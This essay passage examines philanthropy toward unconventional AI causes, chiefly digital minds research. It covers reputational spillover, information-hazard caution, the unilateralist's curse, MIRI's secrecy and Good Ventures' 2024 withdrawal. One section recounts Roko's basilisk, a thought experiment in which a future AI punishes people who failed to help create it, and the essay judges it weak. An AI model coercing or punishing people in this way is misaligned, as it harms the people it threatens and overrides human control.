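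Research on digital minds might also harm AI safety work by confusing people about the risk. It could encourage them to think that AI becomes dangerous when it becomes conscious and turns on its makers, whereas many AI safety researchers think an AI system could cause a disaster without feeling anything. Dreksler and colleagues found some basis for this worry. Fifty-nine percent of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and only 14 percent disagreed. Among the AI researchers, 46 percent agreed and 25 percent disagreed.

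*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing what happens when people hear about AI feelings. Its four experiments, with 2,702 participants, described an AI system as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling the system sentient increased moral consideration for AI in general, but had inconsistent effects on how threatening people found AI and which policies they preferred. Autonomy raised the sense of threat more than sentience did and had no effect on policy preferences. If mentioning sentience badly damaged support for regulating AI, the experiments should probably have shown a consistent fall in that support. However, they tested reactions to a description of an AI system, not to news that an organisation participants respected was spending money on its welfare.

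Ordinary AI safety policies now have broad support. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely American voters, majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards, and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that respondents supported six safety policies, including incident reporting and export controls on chips, whether or not they worried about a future AI catastrophe. The AI Policy Institute's question wording may have raised the support it measured, and neither organisation tested whether strange AI causes reduce support for ordinary policies. Still, people who want an off switch for everyday reasons have little reason to change their minds because somebody else holds a stranger belief about AI.

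A simple survey experiment could test this directly. Researchers would tell half the participants that a funder supports AI safety research and the other half that it supports both AI safety and AI welfare research, then ask everyone how much they trust the funder and how much they want its safety proposals to succeed. With about 1,600 people in each half, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Studying donors or legislative staff would be more useful but much harder, because there are few of them and they seldom fill in surveys.

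### The nanotechnology precedent

In nanotechnology, scientists and officials acted on a fear of spillover. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing, which would use tiny machines to build products by positioning molecules precisely. Some of the machines could copy themselves. Drexler warned that copies that escaped control could spread and consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo".

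By 2000, when the US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative, most researchers who used the word "nanotechnology" were working on materials, chemistry and electronics at very small scales. Their work had little in common with Drexler's idea except the name. That year Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* arguing that humanity should give up some research, including work on self-replicating nanomachines. In Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, a swarm of such machines kills people. Researchers had reason to fear that the public would confuse their work with grey goo.

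Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued that Drexler's machines were impossible. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so a machine that controlled each of them would need many "fingers" in a space too small to hold them. Atoms would also stick to the fingers and not come off. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right positions, and he pointed to enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machinery of living cells, as proof that something similar works. Smalley answered that enzymes need water and that biology can't make steel or silicon crystals. Their exchange appeared in *Chemical & Engineering News* on December 1, 2003, and ended with Smalley's complaint about reputation: "You and people around you have scared our children."

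Two days later President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. The House had earlier passed a version that included a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final act replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", the chemists' term for molecules arranging themselves into larger structures. Drexler and his supporters blamed the change on people who wanted to protect the field's funding and image.

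The act authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. That was a lot to protect, but the study probably did not endanger it. The House had approved its version by a large majority with the stranger wording in place. Public opinion was also friendlier than researchers feared. A telephone survey of 1,536 Americans, published by Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie in 2004, found that people knew little about nanotechnology, expected more benefits than risks, and were more hopeful than worried. The risk they most wanted to avoid was losing privacy to tiny surveillance devices. The public may have been calm partly because scientists had distanced themselves from Drexler, and a single survey can't rule that out.

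Congress dropped Drexler's name for the technology but didn't exclude the subject completely. The same act ordered a study of responsible development that was to cover self-replicating machines, the frightening part of his idea. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, also considered his proposals in its 2006 report *A Matter of Size*. Its committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such manufacturing systems would perform, and recommended funding researchers who could connect the theory to experiments.

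The federal initiative never made those experiments a priority. The field lost very little if Smalley was right, but if Drexler was even partly right, it lost years of work on a manufacturing method that could have been both valuable and dangerous. A feasibility study to help find out which of them was right would have cost a tiny fraction of $3.7 billion. Excluding a subject is hardest to justify when its proponents are asking for a cheap test of whether it deserves more funding.

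### FTX and the reputation of effective altruism

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been one of effective altruism's most prominent donors and had said that the movement inspired him to get rich. The case illustrates spillover from a serious scandal to a movement with real ties to it, though the scandal involved fraud rather than a strange idea.

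Much of the public had no opinion of the movement to change. Earlier in 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that often surveys the movement, had estimated that only a few percent of American adults knew what effective altruism was. The damage was easier to find among members. When Rethink Priorities surveyed them that December, their average satisfaction with the movement had fallen by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale. More than 30 percent said they had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures.

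These results fit the earlier arithmetic, in which a scandal most affects the people who already know about the connection. Donors belong to that group. Moskovitz said outsiders had come to see him as another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview, although the two men's foundations were separate. A survey of the public would miss a few rich people who quietly decided not to get involved.

### Where the bad press fell

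Good Ventures withdrew from digital minds and other areas in 2024, for reasons that Moskovitz said went well beyond publicity. One participant in the online debate argued that the cuts would do little for anyone's reputation, because nearly all the bad press of the previous year had concerned subjects that would keep their funding, with Wytham Abbey the main possible exception. According to this participant, reporters had written about extinction risk from AI, billionaire philanthropy and FTX, and had made only a few passing remarks about digital sentience.

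The best-known criticism from that period supports the claim. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Washington Post* article that called extinction risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who compared belief in it to a religion. The *Nature* editorial criticized the same idea. But the participant had relied on a quick search, and no one in the debate produced a systematic count.

Even an accurate count of hostile articles would need adjusting for the size of each cause. Journalists write about organisations that spend a lot of money and influence governments, and in 2023 digital minds research did neither. A new cause may have no bad press because it is too small for anyone to attack. If an area receives 1 percent of the money and 1 percent of the hostile articles, it attracts as much hostility per dollar as everything else.

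Another participant thought a hostile article would be easy to write. He had found that even highly educated friends considered research on the welfare of future AI very strange, and that many flatly opposed spending money on it. He imagined an article about rich people in Silicon Valley who spend millions on the welfare of robot minds that don't exist yet, while millions of real minds suffer. One reply was that a hostile writer can make almost any work sound ridiculous, so being able to imagine an ugly headline is poor evidence of real danger. That is true, but a writer would have to distort very little to produce this one.

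AI welfare attracted a powerful critic once companies took it up. Dreksler and colleagues note that in 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". He was criticizing AI welfare itself. Spillover would require people to hold AI welfare against AI safety too, and Coefficient Giving's safety grants, which grew that year, showed no sign of that.

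## How caution about harmful information keeps a cause small

Some advocates keep quiet about a strange idea because they fear ridicule, and some because they think it could do harm if it spread. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information.

He listed many kinds, three of which matter here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without further help. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a danger that is already public. People who want to do harm have many methods to choose from, and they can learn from experts' worries which are the most promising.

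The usual worry about publishing work on unconventional AI causes is that a theoretical insight might help somebody build more powerful AI, or that an argument about future suffering might lead a reader to do something terrible. Such risks are hard to judge. They are also hard to edit out, because an essay may have nothing left once its author removes the dangerous idea. These causes seldom involve data hazards, such as a dangerous genetic sequence, which a biologist can often leave out while publishing the rest of a paper.

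### What secrecy costs a cause

A group that withholds its main argument can't make its case publicly. Most donors and most researchers who might have joined the work never hear of the problem, and outside experts can't review the argument. The few donors told in private have to rely on the group's word, or on an adviser who has seen more than they have. For example, Longview Philanthropy's private funds can support confidential projects, but their donors then depend on the judgement of Longview's staff.

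This can stop a grant even when the donor has no fear of embarrassment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 percent of projects in a new area are good, and that outside reviewers approve 80 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. The chance that an approved project is good is then

P(good | approved) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%.

A secret project that nobody has reviewed stays at an estimated 20 percent chance of success. A donor who wants at least a one in three chance would fund the approved project and refuse the secret one, even if the two were equally good.

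Secrecy also keeps bad arguments from being corrected. The people who see a private argument are usually friends of its author, and those who find it unconvincing tend to leave without writing a rebuttal. Anyone who finds a mistake can't warn others without repeating the argument. The decision to keep an idea secret also often depends on the idea being right, which outsiders can't check. Bostrom's definition covers only true information, but people who withhold a false and frightening argument will usually believe it is true.

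### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) makes the best general argument for caution. The unilateralist's curse is that when each of several people can act alone, the one who most overestimates the act's value decides whether it happens, so harmful acts happen too often. One of the paper's examples is the arrival of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

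Suppose that n people each know something that would do harm if it got out. Each wants to publish only if publication would do good, and each wrongly judges it safe with probability p. One person holds back with probability 1 − p. If their mistakes are independent, all n hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one of them publishes is

P(release) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1 and n = 10, the chance that the secret gets out is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, even though each person is right nine times out of ten. This can happen without anyone being selfish or biased towards publishing.

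Bostrom and colleagues derive p, the chance that a given person thinks publication would do good, from the size of people's errors. They assume that each person's estimate of the value of publishing equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16 percent. With four such people, the chance of release is about 50 percent.

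The reverse problem arises when any one member of a group can block something useful. The table extends the example to other decision rules. It assumes that each of the ten people misjudges a harmful text as useful 10 percent of the time, and a useful one as harmful equally often.

| Who decides | Harmful text gets out | Useful text gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 65% | Almost 100% |
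| One named person | 10% | 90% |
| At least six of the ten must agree | 0.01% | 99.8% |
| All ten must agree | Almost 0% | 35% |

Small research communities that worry about information hazards can slip from the top row to the bottom one. If a group of ten careful people publishes only what no member objects to, it will suppress about two thirds of its useful work, including work that might have persuaded a funder.

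Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone. One of the ways they describe to follow it is to share evidence and reasoning, which may resolve the disagreement. But when the dispute is about whether to disclose information, sharing that information widely already discloses it. The majority vote in the table has the same drawback, since all ten voters have to know the secret.

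People who can't talk to each other can still correct for the curse. Each can suppose that they are the only one in favour, in which case their own estimate is probably too high. In one version of the model, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each of four people should publish only if they estimate the benefit to be above 1, instead of above zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adds that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw that affects every kind of agent, when someone who understands it can allow for it.

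The last method is to let an institution or a chosen person decide, even if one privately disagrees. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, sums this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". It mentions a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for information especially easy to misuse, and to take outside advice about publishing it.

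All these figures depend on people making mistakes independently. If the ten people have read the same books and share one judgement, the chance of a harmful release is 10 percent however many of them there are, and a vote is no better than a single decision. If they share a judgement half the time and otherwise err independently, the chance that at least one publishes is about 38 percent. Researchers on a strange topic often know each other and think alike, so the formula probably overstates their risk. It fits better for strangers or for several donors deciding independently.

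The formula also applies only to releases that really are harmful. When information is useful, letting anyone publish it is an advantage, because a few overcautious people can't suppress it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action has mostly benefited the world, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues as conceding that history does not clearly support their principle. In the ten-person example, if a harmful release does as much damage as a useful one does good, more than about 15 percent of the texts must be harmful before letting one person decide is better than letting anyone publish. If the possible harm is far greater than the possible benefit, as with a dangerous pathogen, a much smaller share is enough.

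### The guidelines on s-risks

In 2019 researchers who worked on s-risks applied this kind of caution to their own philosophy. Many of them held suffering-focused views, which give special weight to preventing suffering. *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) set out public communication rules for the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a nonprofit whose s-risk work later continued as the Center on Long-Term Risk.

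Vollmer and colleagues worried about readers who combined three beliefs: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that people should always do what they think is best even when it goes against nearly everyone else's values, and that they should act on their ideas literally. Such a reader might decide that human extinction would be good and try to bring it about. They knew of no case of anyone turning to violence for these reasons, but a very small chance per reader can add up. If an essay had 100,000 readers and each had an independent one in a million chance of attempting something violent, the chance that at least one would do so is nearly 10 percent. Those numbers are invented, and almost any such attempt would fail, but a careful author might still hesitate because of this risk.

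The guidelines covered everything from social media to scholarly papers. Vollmer and colleagues asked authors to write about practical ways of reducing s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall. They asked authors who did discuss the deeper questions to go beyond academic norms in presenting the best arguments against their own position, to promote cooperation with people who held other values, and to describe suffering vividly only where essential. Riskier texts could circulate privately among researchers, which Vollmer and colleagues said had already raised awareness of s-risks. They told authors not to lie, and to choose honesty over cooperation whenever the two conflicted.

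Nick Beckstead, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, wrote a companion document, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019), for people who focused on extinction. He asked them to acknowledge that a future without extinction might still contain great suffering, and to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers would dispute. Open Philanthropy, MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and several prominent philosophers endorsed the guidelines, which he did not intend for publication.

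In July 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $1 million over two years for EAF. The yearly amount, $500,000, was about half of EAF's planned budget for 2020. Beckstead was one of the two staff members who investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy explained on its grant page, *Effective Altruism Foundation*, that speculative, suffering-focused work "needs to be communicated about carefully" and could otherwise be counterproductive. It had felt ambivalent about EAF's work for this reason. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage more emphasis on goals that people with different values share.

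In its review of 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) said that it had worked with Beckstead on the two guidelines documents, and that it expected its own to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, giving the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. The philosopher Simon Knutsson, who had worked on s-risks at EAF's research institute, inferred from a conversation with an EAF manager that the grant might not have happened without the guidelines. He also wrote that he had essentially been told he could probably get funding if he followed them (Knutsson 2019). He asked both organisations whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, and neither answered. His account is second-hand and comes from a committed critic, and no published document makes the guidelines a condition of the grant. But EAF's statement is good evidence that it saw careful communication as a way to attract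 funding.

Knutsson also objected to how the guidelines affected research. After a journal accepted his paper on an argument about world destruction, an EAF director asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract. Knutsson refused, and the director dropped the matter. Such a request is milder than censorship, but it carries more weight when it comes from someone who helps run an organisation that gives out research grants.

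A commenter on EAF's review thought the bargain was lopsided because writers focused on extinction only had to mention outcomes they already considered terrible, while suffering-focused writers had to weaken the case for their own values. EAF replied that balanced arguments would persuade more people, and that its workshops and early drafts had drawn far more engagement than its previous writing. It also admitted it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner. It made them public in December 2019.

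So caution probably increased the money for s-risk research in this case, but it restricted the public argument that might have convinced new people that s-risks deserve priority over extinction. The cause came to rely more on sympathetic insiders and one large funder, and less on strangers. EAF circulated nine internal articles and working papers to workshop participants in 2019, but said it had fallen short of its goals for written research that it could publish or share with peers.

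### Roko's basilisk

Trying to suppress an idea can also make it famous. In 2010 a user called Roko posted a thought experiment on the discussion site LessWrong, suggesting that a future all-powerful AI might punish people who had failed to help create it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years.

*Roko's Basilisk*, an article on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes the ban as part of a general policy against spreading possible information hazards, and reports that it backfired. Other websites took up the story because the subject was forbidden. According to one user's account in *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama (2022)*, the critical site RationalWiki presented the idea as something LessWrong's users believed. RationalWiki ranked high in Google's results at the time, so people who looked up LessWrong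 found the story, and journalists repeated it. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* recounts how the thought experiment later reached celebrity news.

The argument was also weak. Carrying out such a threat would require a lot of shared information and trust between the AI and the person it threatened, and there is no sign of either. The ban made it harder for people on LessWrong to explain this. One commenter in *Today's xkcd*, a later LessWrong discussion, complained that the official position was buried in comments with long chains of references, which made it less convincing than a well-formatted article, even a misleading one. Yudkowsky eventually accepted that trying to suppress the post had been a mistake.

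Bostrom warned in his 2011 paper that clumsy suppression often backfires, because people infer that a forbidden idea must be valuable. *Exploring the Streisand Effect* adds that people find censorship interesting whatever the censored material contains. The basilisk doesn't show that suppression usually fails, though, because nobody hears about the ideas that were suppressed successfully. A quiet agreement not to write something also gives journalists less to report than a deleted post and a public ban.

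Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, so the story could easily have put off donors who were looking into AI risk for the first time. It is unknown whether the institute lost any donations because of it. Bostrom observed in the same paper that able researchers and their sponsors tend to avoid subjects that attract crackpots. A ban that made AI risk look like a cult's secret doctrine would have given them another reason to stay away.

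### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its research. Its executive director, Nate Soares, called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default" in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018). Most results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

MIRI was trying to clarify basic concepts, such as what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a chosen goal. Soares thought the resulting theory might make AI safer without making it more powerful, much as interval arithmetic lets programmers put bounds on rounding errors without speeding up their calculations. In that case, he thought MIRI should share it widely. But the theory might instead help researchers build more powerful AI, as probability theory helped them discover modern machine learning. Nobody could tell in advance which it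 would be, and working out an insight's consequences might take years, so Soares favoured long delays before release.

Soares had other reasons for the policy that had little to do with danger. Explaining half-formed ideas took time, and he doubted that outsiders would gain much from it. MIRI's researchers reported that they thought more freely in closed rooms and at closed retreats, where they didn't have to ask whether each new idea was safe to share. These researchers already favoured the policy, and nobody compared the results of open and closed work. Soares acknowledged that the policy would disappoint people interested in AI safety, and that explaining its thinking was no longer a priority for MIRI.

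Donors kept giving to the institute. A fundraiser that MIRI (2018) opened days after the announcement raised $946,981 from 345 donors, well above its first target of $500,000 but below its second of $1.2 million. Open Philanthropy followed a grant in February 2019 with another of $7,703,750, an amount set by combining committee members' judgements. MIRI could also still recruit. Its *2018 in review* (2019) lists three new research staff since its 2017 fundraiser, including the well-known programmer Edward Kmett, and MIRI expected six to eight hires by the end of 2019.

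Secrecy alone therefore doesn't make funding impossible. But MIRI had spent 18 years building a reputation and had published earlier results that donors could examine. The donors who stayed were trusting its people, and had little way to tell whether the research was going well. A new group working on digital minds would have no such record, and most funders would reasonably refuse to fund research it couldn't show anyone.

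MIRI's leaders came to regard their past alignment research as a failure, and in 2024 MIRI turned towards policy and public outreach. Secrecy may not have been to blame, since ambitious theoretical research often fails in the open too. But other researchers couldn't correct the work while it was under way, and they can learn little from results they have never seen. The danger Soares feared also looks smaller in hindsight. He had written that it would matter less if existing deep learning methods were already close to producing very powerful AI. AI has since advanced rapidly through those methods, which were not MIRI's main focus.

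### The public warning on mirror life

Biologists recently handled a possible information hazard, mirror bacteria, differently. In living things, DNA is right-handed and the amino acids in proteins are left-handed. A mirror organism would reverse both. Some scientists had taken early steps towards creating mirror bacteria. A group that included experts in immunology, ecology and biosecurity examined the danger in private before going public. Its members were sceptical at first but became deeply concerned.

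On December 12, 2024, 38 authors from nine countries published a warning about mirror organisms in *Science*. Stanford University's *Potential risks of mirror life* (2024) describes the risks they identified, including untreatable infections and irreversible damage to ecosystems. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms without convincing new evidence that it was safe. A 300-page technical report accompanied the paper, according to JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from mirror bacteria*. Several of the authors also helped plan events in France, Britain and Singapore during 2025 where others could scrutinise the findings, according to *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks (2024)*.

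Publication created an attention hazard by revealing that experts feared mirror bacteria. The authors had good reasons to accept this. They thought nobody would be able to make such organisms for at least a decade, which left time to act before anyone could misuse the idea. Scientists were also moving towards the danger without realising it, and could not have agreed to stop unless someone told them. Critics can now look for mistakes in the argument, and a donor considering funding further work can hire one of them.

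Researchers on unconventional AI causes could copy part of this procedure by letting a varied group, including sceptics, examine an idea in private and then publishing as much of the reasoning as the group considers safe. EAF did something similar when it published a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, which made a practical case for s-risk research without arguing that the future would be bad overall. The procedure works less well for the kind of theory that worried Soares, because a panel can assess a danger already described to it but can't foresee everything that might follow from a new concept. It also requires many willing experts. The mirror-life group could draw on established sciences, but a field with a handful of researchers may have nobody outside it who is qualified to check the argument and willing to put their name to the result.

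## How a large donor withdraws: Good Ventures and digital minds, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation Dustin Moskovitz shares with Cari Tuna, dropped several small funding areas and ruled out funding for digital minds. Moskovitz then answered critics at length in an online discussion. Donors seldom explain such refusals in public, so his answers are some of the best direct evidence of why a billionaire donor might turn down a strange idea that his own advisers want to explore.

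### What Good Ventures announced

Good Ventures was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It kept all its main programmes and still planned to give more through Open Philanthropy, its grant adviser (now Coefficient Giving). But by default it would take on no new causes in the near term. The foundation stated that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made this decision.

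It also assured the affected grantees that the decision did not reflect on the value of their work, and acknowledged that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good. The assurance proves little, because a foundation has reason to be polite to grantees it is dropping. But the acknowledgement is much stronger evidence of a real obstacle than a cause's lack of money alone, because a funder gains nothing obvious by admitting that it will refuse good grants.

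Five percent of a very large budget can be all the money a small field has. A foundation that gives $600 million a year (an invented figure) could close nine sub-causes worth $3 million each and cut its total giving by only 4.5 percent.

Good Ventures had already told the grantees who were immediately affected, and Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, apologised to them for the surprise. He warned that his staff would now need a stronger case before recommending any grant that might take up much of Good Ventures' attention. This gave program officers a new reason to avoid unusual projects, even in areas that Good Ventures still funded.

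### Which areas lost funding

Good Ventures did not publish the list. Berger gave research on whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration as an example of a new focus area that his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures did not plan to fund. So the foundation ruled out digital minds before Open Philanthropy had built a programme in that area. Berger asked interested donors to get in touch.

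The other names came from grantees and people who had talked to them. One participant in the discussion listed the welfare of wild animals, the welfare of invertebrates (including farmed shrimp) and gene editing. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, reported that it was affected. Lightcone is the nonprofit behind the LessWrong site and a conference venue in Berkeley. It serves the "rationality community", a loose network of people who try to improve their reasoning and often worry about AI.

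Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes Lightcone as saying that, under the new rule, Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for projects involved in almost any amount of "rationality community building", even if this was a small part of their work and they had a strong case on other grounds. Lightcone added that the exact limits were still unclear. Pollock points out that this account is far more explicit than anything in the foundation's own statement.

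| Area | Who reported it | What Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy added |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Berger | Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore it |
| Farmed invertebrates | Rethink Priorities and others | Moskovitz lacked conviction about insect welfare |
| Wild animals | Rethink Priorities and others | Nothing specific |
| Rationality community building | Habryka | Moskovitz no longer wanted to be responsible for that community |
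| Gene editing | One participant | Nothing specific |

The missing list made it harder for other donors to help. A small donor asked for it on the day's discussion thread, hoping to learn which fields had become short of money, and another participant wondered how potential funders of invertebrate welfare would learn that they were needed. Moskovitz replied to a similar request that he preferred to be less open about specific decisions, because people used each new detail to attack him. A comment on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, the LessWrong page for a 2025 podcast about the affair, quotes his phrase for this, "additional attack surface area". Moskovitz later explained that he meant attacks from within effective altruism, where people wanted to debate the boundary of every decision.

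### Moskovitz's reasons

In its statement, Good Ventures attributed the withdrawal to rapid growth: it had added many areas in a couple of years, and its leaders had underestimated how much time and energy each would take. They wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt more committed to. Moskovitz said that money had felt almost unlimited during the expansion, and that he and his colleagues had assumed everything else was too. But energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence are scarcer than money, and he wanted to give more of them to AI safety.

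These are non-financial costs, the burdens a grant places on the donor besides the money, including the work of defending it. Moskovitz was willing to accept them for work he strongly believed in. His example was the foundation's national political work, which made him anxious about retribution but he intended to continue that year. He lacked that conviction about insect welfare. It cost little money, and he thought somebody might yet convince him, but after a long time he still wasn't sure it deserved funding ahead of chickens, cows or pigs. He would have preferred to hand it to a donor who felt strongly about it.

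When Good Ventures decided what to cut, it looked for areas that combined low conviction with what Moskovitz called the "highest pain potential". On this account, a strange idea could survive if he believed in it or if it caused him no trouble. Digital minds met both criteria for cutting because it was a new subject on which he had not formed a strong view, and others could easily ridicule it.

He also felt responsible for what his grantees did with the money. At first he had tried to remove only the grants that caused problems, but he couldn't predict which those would be from his impressions when the grants were made. He could not get to know every grantee, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the decisions to its staff. More than once, he discovered that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. A broad exclusion would prevent this, and he accepted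 that it would also stop some good work.

Many of Moskovitz's complaints about grantees concerned the rationality community. Its members try to judge a person's ideas on one subject separately from that person's views on others, which they call decoupling. Moskovitz thought this had led them to welcome people with fringe opinions so long as they were right about at least one unpopular thing. Habryka disputed this and said the community was very selective about whom it respected. Moskovitz was objecting to the people associated with the research and did not particularly object to the research itself.

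### Why small areas go first

One participant asked why digital minds research should take up more of the foundation's attention than technical AI safety. It didn't have to. Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that a donor funds one area with $50 million a year and another with $1 million. In both areas each dollar produces $1 more value than it would in its next-best use. The donor has to follow the debates, meet people and answer critics in each area, and this costs attention worth $5 million a year however much money the area receives. The net gain from keeping an area is then

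net gain = (surplus per dollar × size of area) − cost of attention.

For the large area this is 50 − 5 = $45 million, and for the small one it is 1 − 5 = −$4 million. The donor drops the small area, even though a dollar does as much good there as in the large one. With these numbers, the donor would drop any area that receives less than $5 million a year, unless its surplus per dollar is unusually high. The $1 million area would need a surplus of more than $5 per dollar for the donor to keep it.

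This fits Good Ventures' choice to withdraw from several small areas but no whole programme. Moskovitz also described the problem this way, writing that insect welfare was not a lot of money in itself, but that the number of small areas like it kept growing. Some areas were probably a greater burden on his attention than others, since he found it more tiring to spend energy on work he doubted.

The example also helps explain why the cuts came in 2024. For years Open Philanthropy had struggled mainly to find enough outstanding grants to reach Good Ventures' spending targets. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, Good Ventures was by then approaching the level of spending needed for its founders to give away their fortune in their lifetimes. When money would otherwise have sat unspent, a grant to the small area might have been worth $6 more per dollar than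 the alternative, for a net gain of $1 million. Once the alternative is another excellent grant, the surplus falls to $1 per dollar and the area becomes a burden, even though nothing about the area has changed.

A less famous donor who enjoys the subject and whom no journalist follows could reasonably keep it. That donor might lose only $200,000 worth of attention and come out $800,000 ahead. Moskovitz was therefore being consistent when he said that he wanted others to fund the areas he was leaving, because the work can be worth funding even if it is a bad use of his attention.

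But the calculation leaves out growth. Suppose the small area might become a $50 million area next year, with a net gain of $45 million, and the donor can leave if it doesn't. Keeping it for a year costs $4 million, so the donor should keep it if the chance of such growth is above 4/45, or about 9 percent. Few small areas grow that fast, but AI safety also began as a small area, and a donor who always drops small areas will miss any others like it.

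### Public relations or a judgement on merit

Several participants suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. Habryka had two guesses about the real reason. One was that Moskovitz and Tuna didn't think the areas were valuable and Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade them. The other was that the couple objected to work that could damage their public reputation, or that was "weird" in a way that might cause them other problems.

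Moskovitz rejected the first guess, saying he generally believed all the areas were valuable in expectation. He called the second basically right and added that the burden fell on the whole movement too. He gave digital minds as an example, because research on them could make people think that AI safety researchers are afraid of conscious machines like the one in the *Terminator* films.

Moskovitz later withdrew this comment because he thought everyone had misunderstood it. He had been agreeing that strange work has many kinds of cost, but readers took him to be confessing to a worry about publicity. Habryka replied that his own point had never been about publicity alone. Moskovitz also wrote that he hadn't intended to argue against digital minds research and that he included digital minds in the circle of moral concern. The *Terminator* remark shows that confusion about AI safety had occurred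 to him as one of the costs, but it would be unfair to quote it as his settled explanation.

Habryka still considered reputation the main reason for the withdrawal. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a podcast interview that Timothy Telleen-Lawton and Elizabeth Van Nostrand published in May 2025, he argued that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, according to Habryka, a project had to be *obviously* low in reputational risk, because Open Philanthropy's employees had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts call the interview "pretty one sided".

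Concern about public relations does not easily explain the withdrawal. Moskovitz kept the political work that exposed him to retribution, and most of the previous year's bad press had concerned subjects that he went on funding. He also hoped that someone else would pay for digital minds research, which he would have had no reason to do if he thought it worthless, so a judgment about merit does not easily explain the withdrawal either. Another participant suggested that he simply wanted to take responsibility for everything he funded and to do fewer things well. Moskovitz said this was part of the reason.

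Habryka's account of the staff is compatible with Moskovitz's account of his attention, and I think they explain more together than either does alone.

A program officer who could spend an hour with the donor might save a good project that looked risky. Without that hour, the officer has to guess what the donor would tolerate, and a careful officer will drop any project the donor might reject. A donor's limited attention can therefore make an organisation more timid than the donor would be.

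### Habryka's objections and Moskovitz's replies

Habryka was an interested party, because his organisation had become ineligible for Good Ventures' money and he thought the combined grantmaking of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was bad for the world overall. He also gave the most detailed criticism of the decision, and Moskovitz answered much of it.

He began with the research itself. It would surprise him, he wrote, if digital minds work turned out to be costly in publicity, and a movement that tries to control new minds without asking whether they matter morally had lost its way. Moskovitz did not dispute that somebody should ask. He replied that the work needed little money at this stage, and that he hoped for a funder who would also take on the intellectual and communications work that came with it. (Another participant thought most questions about digital minds could wait until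 AI was far more advanced, which is an argument about timing.)

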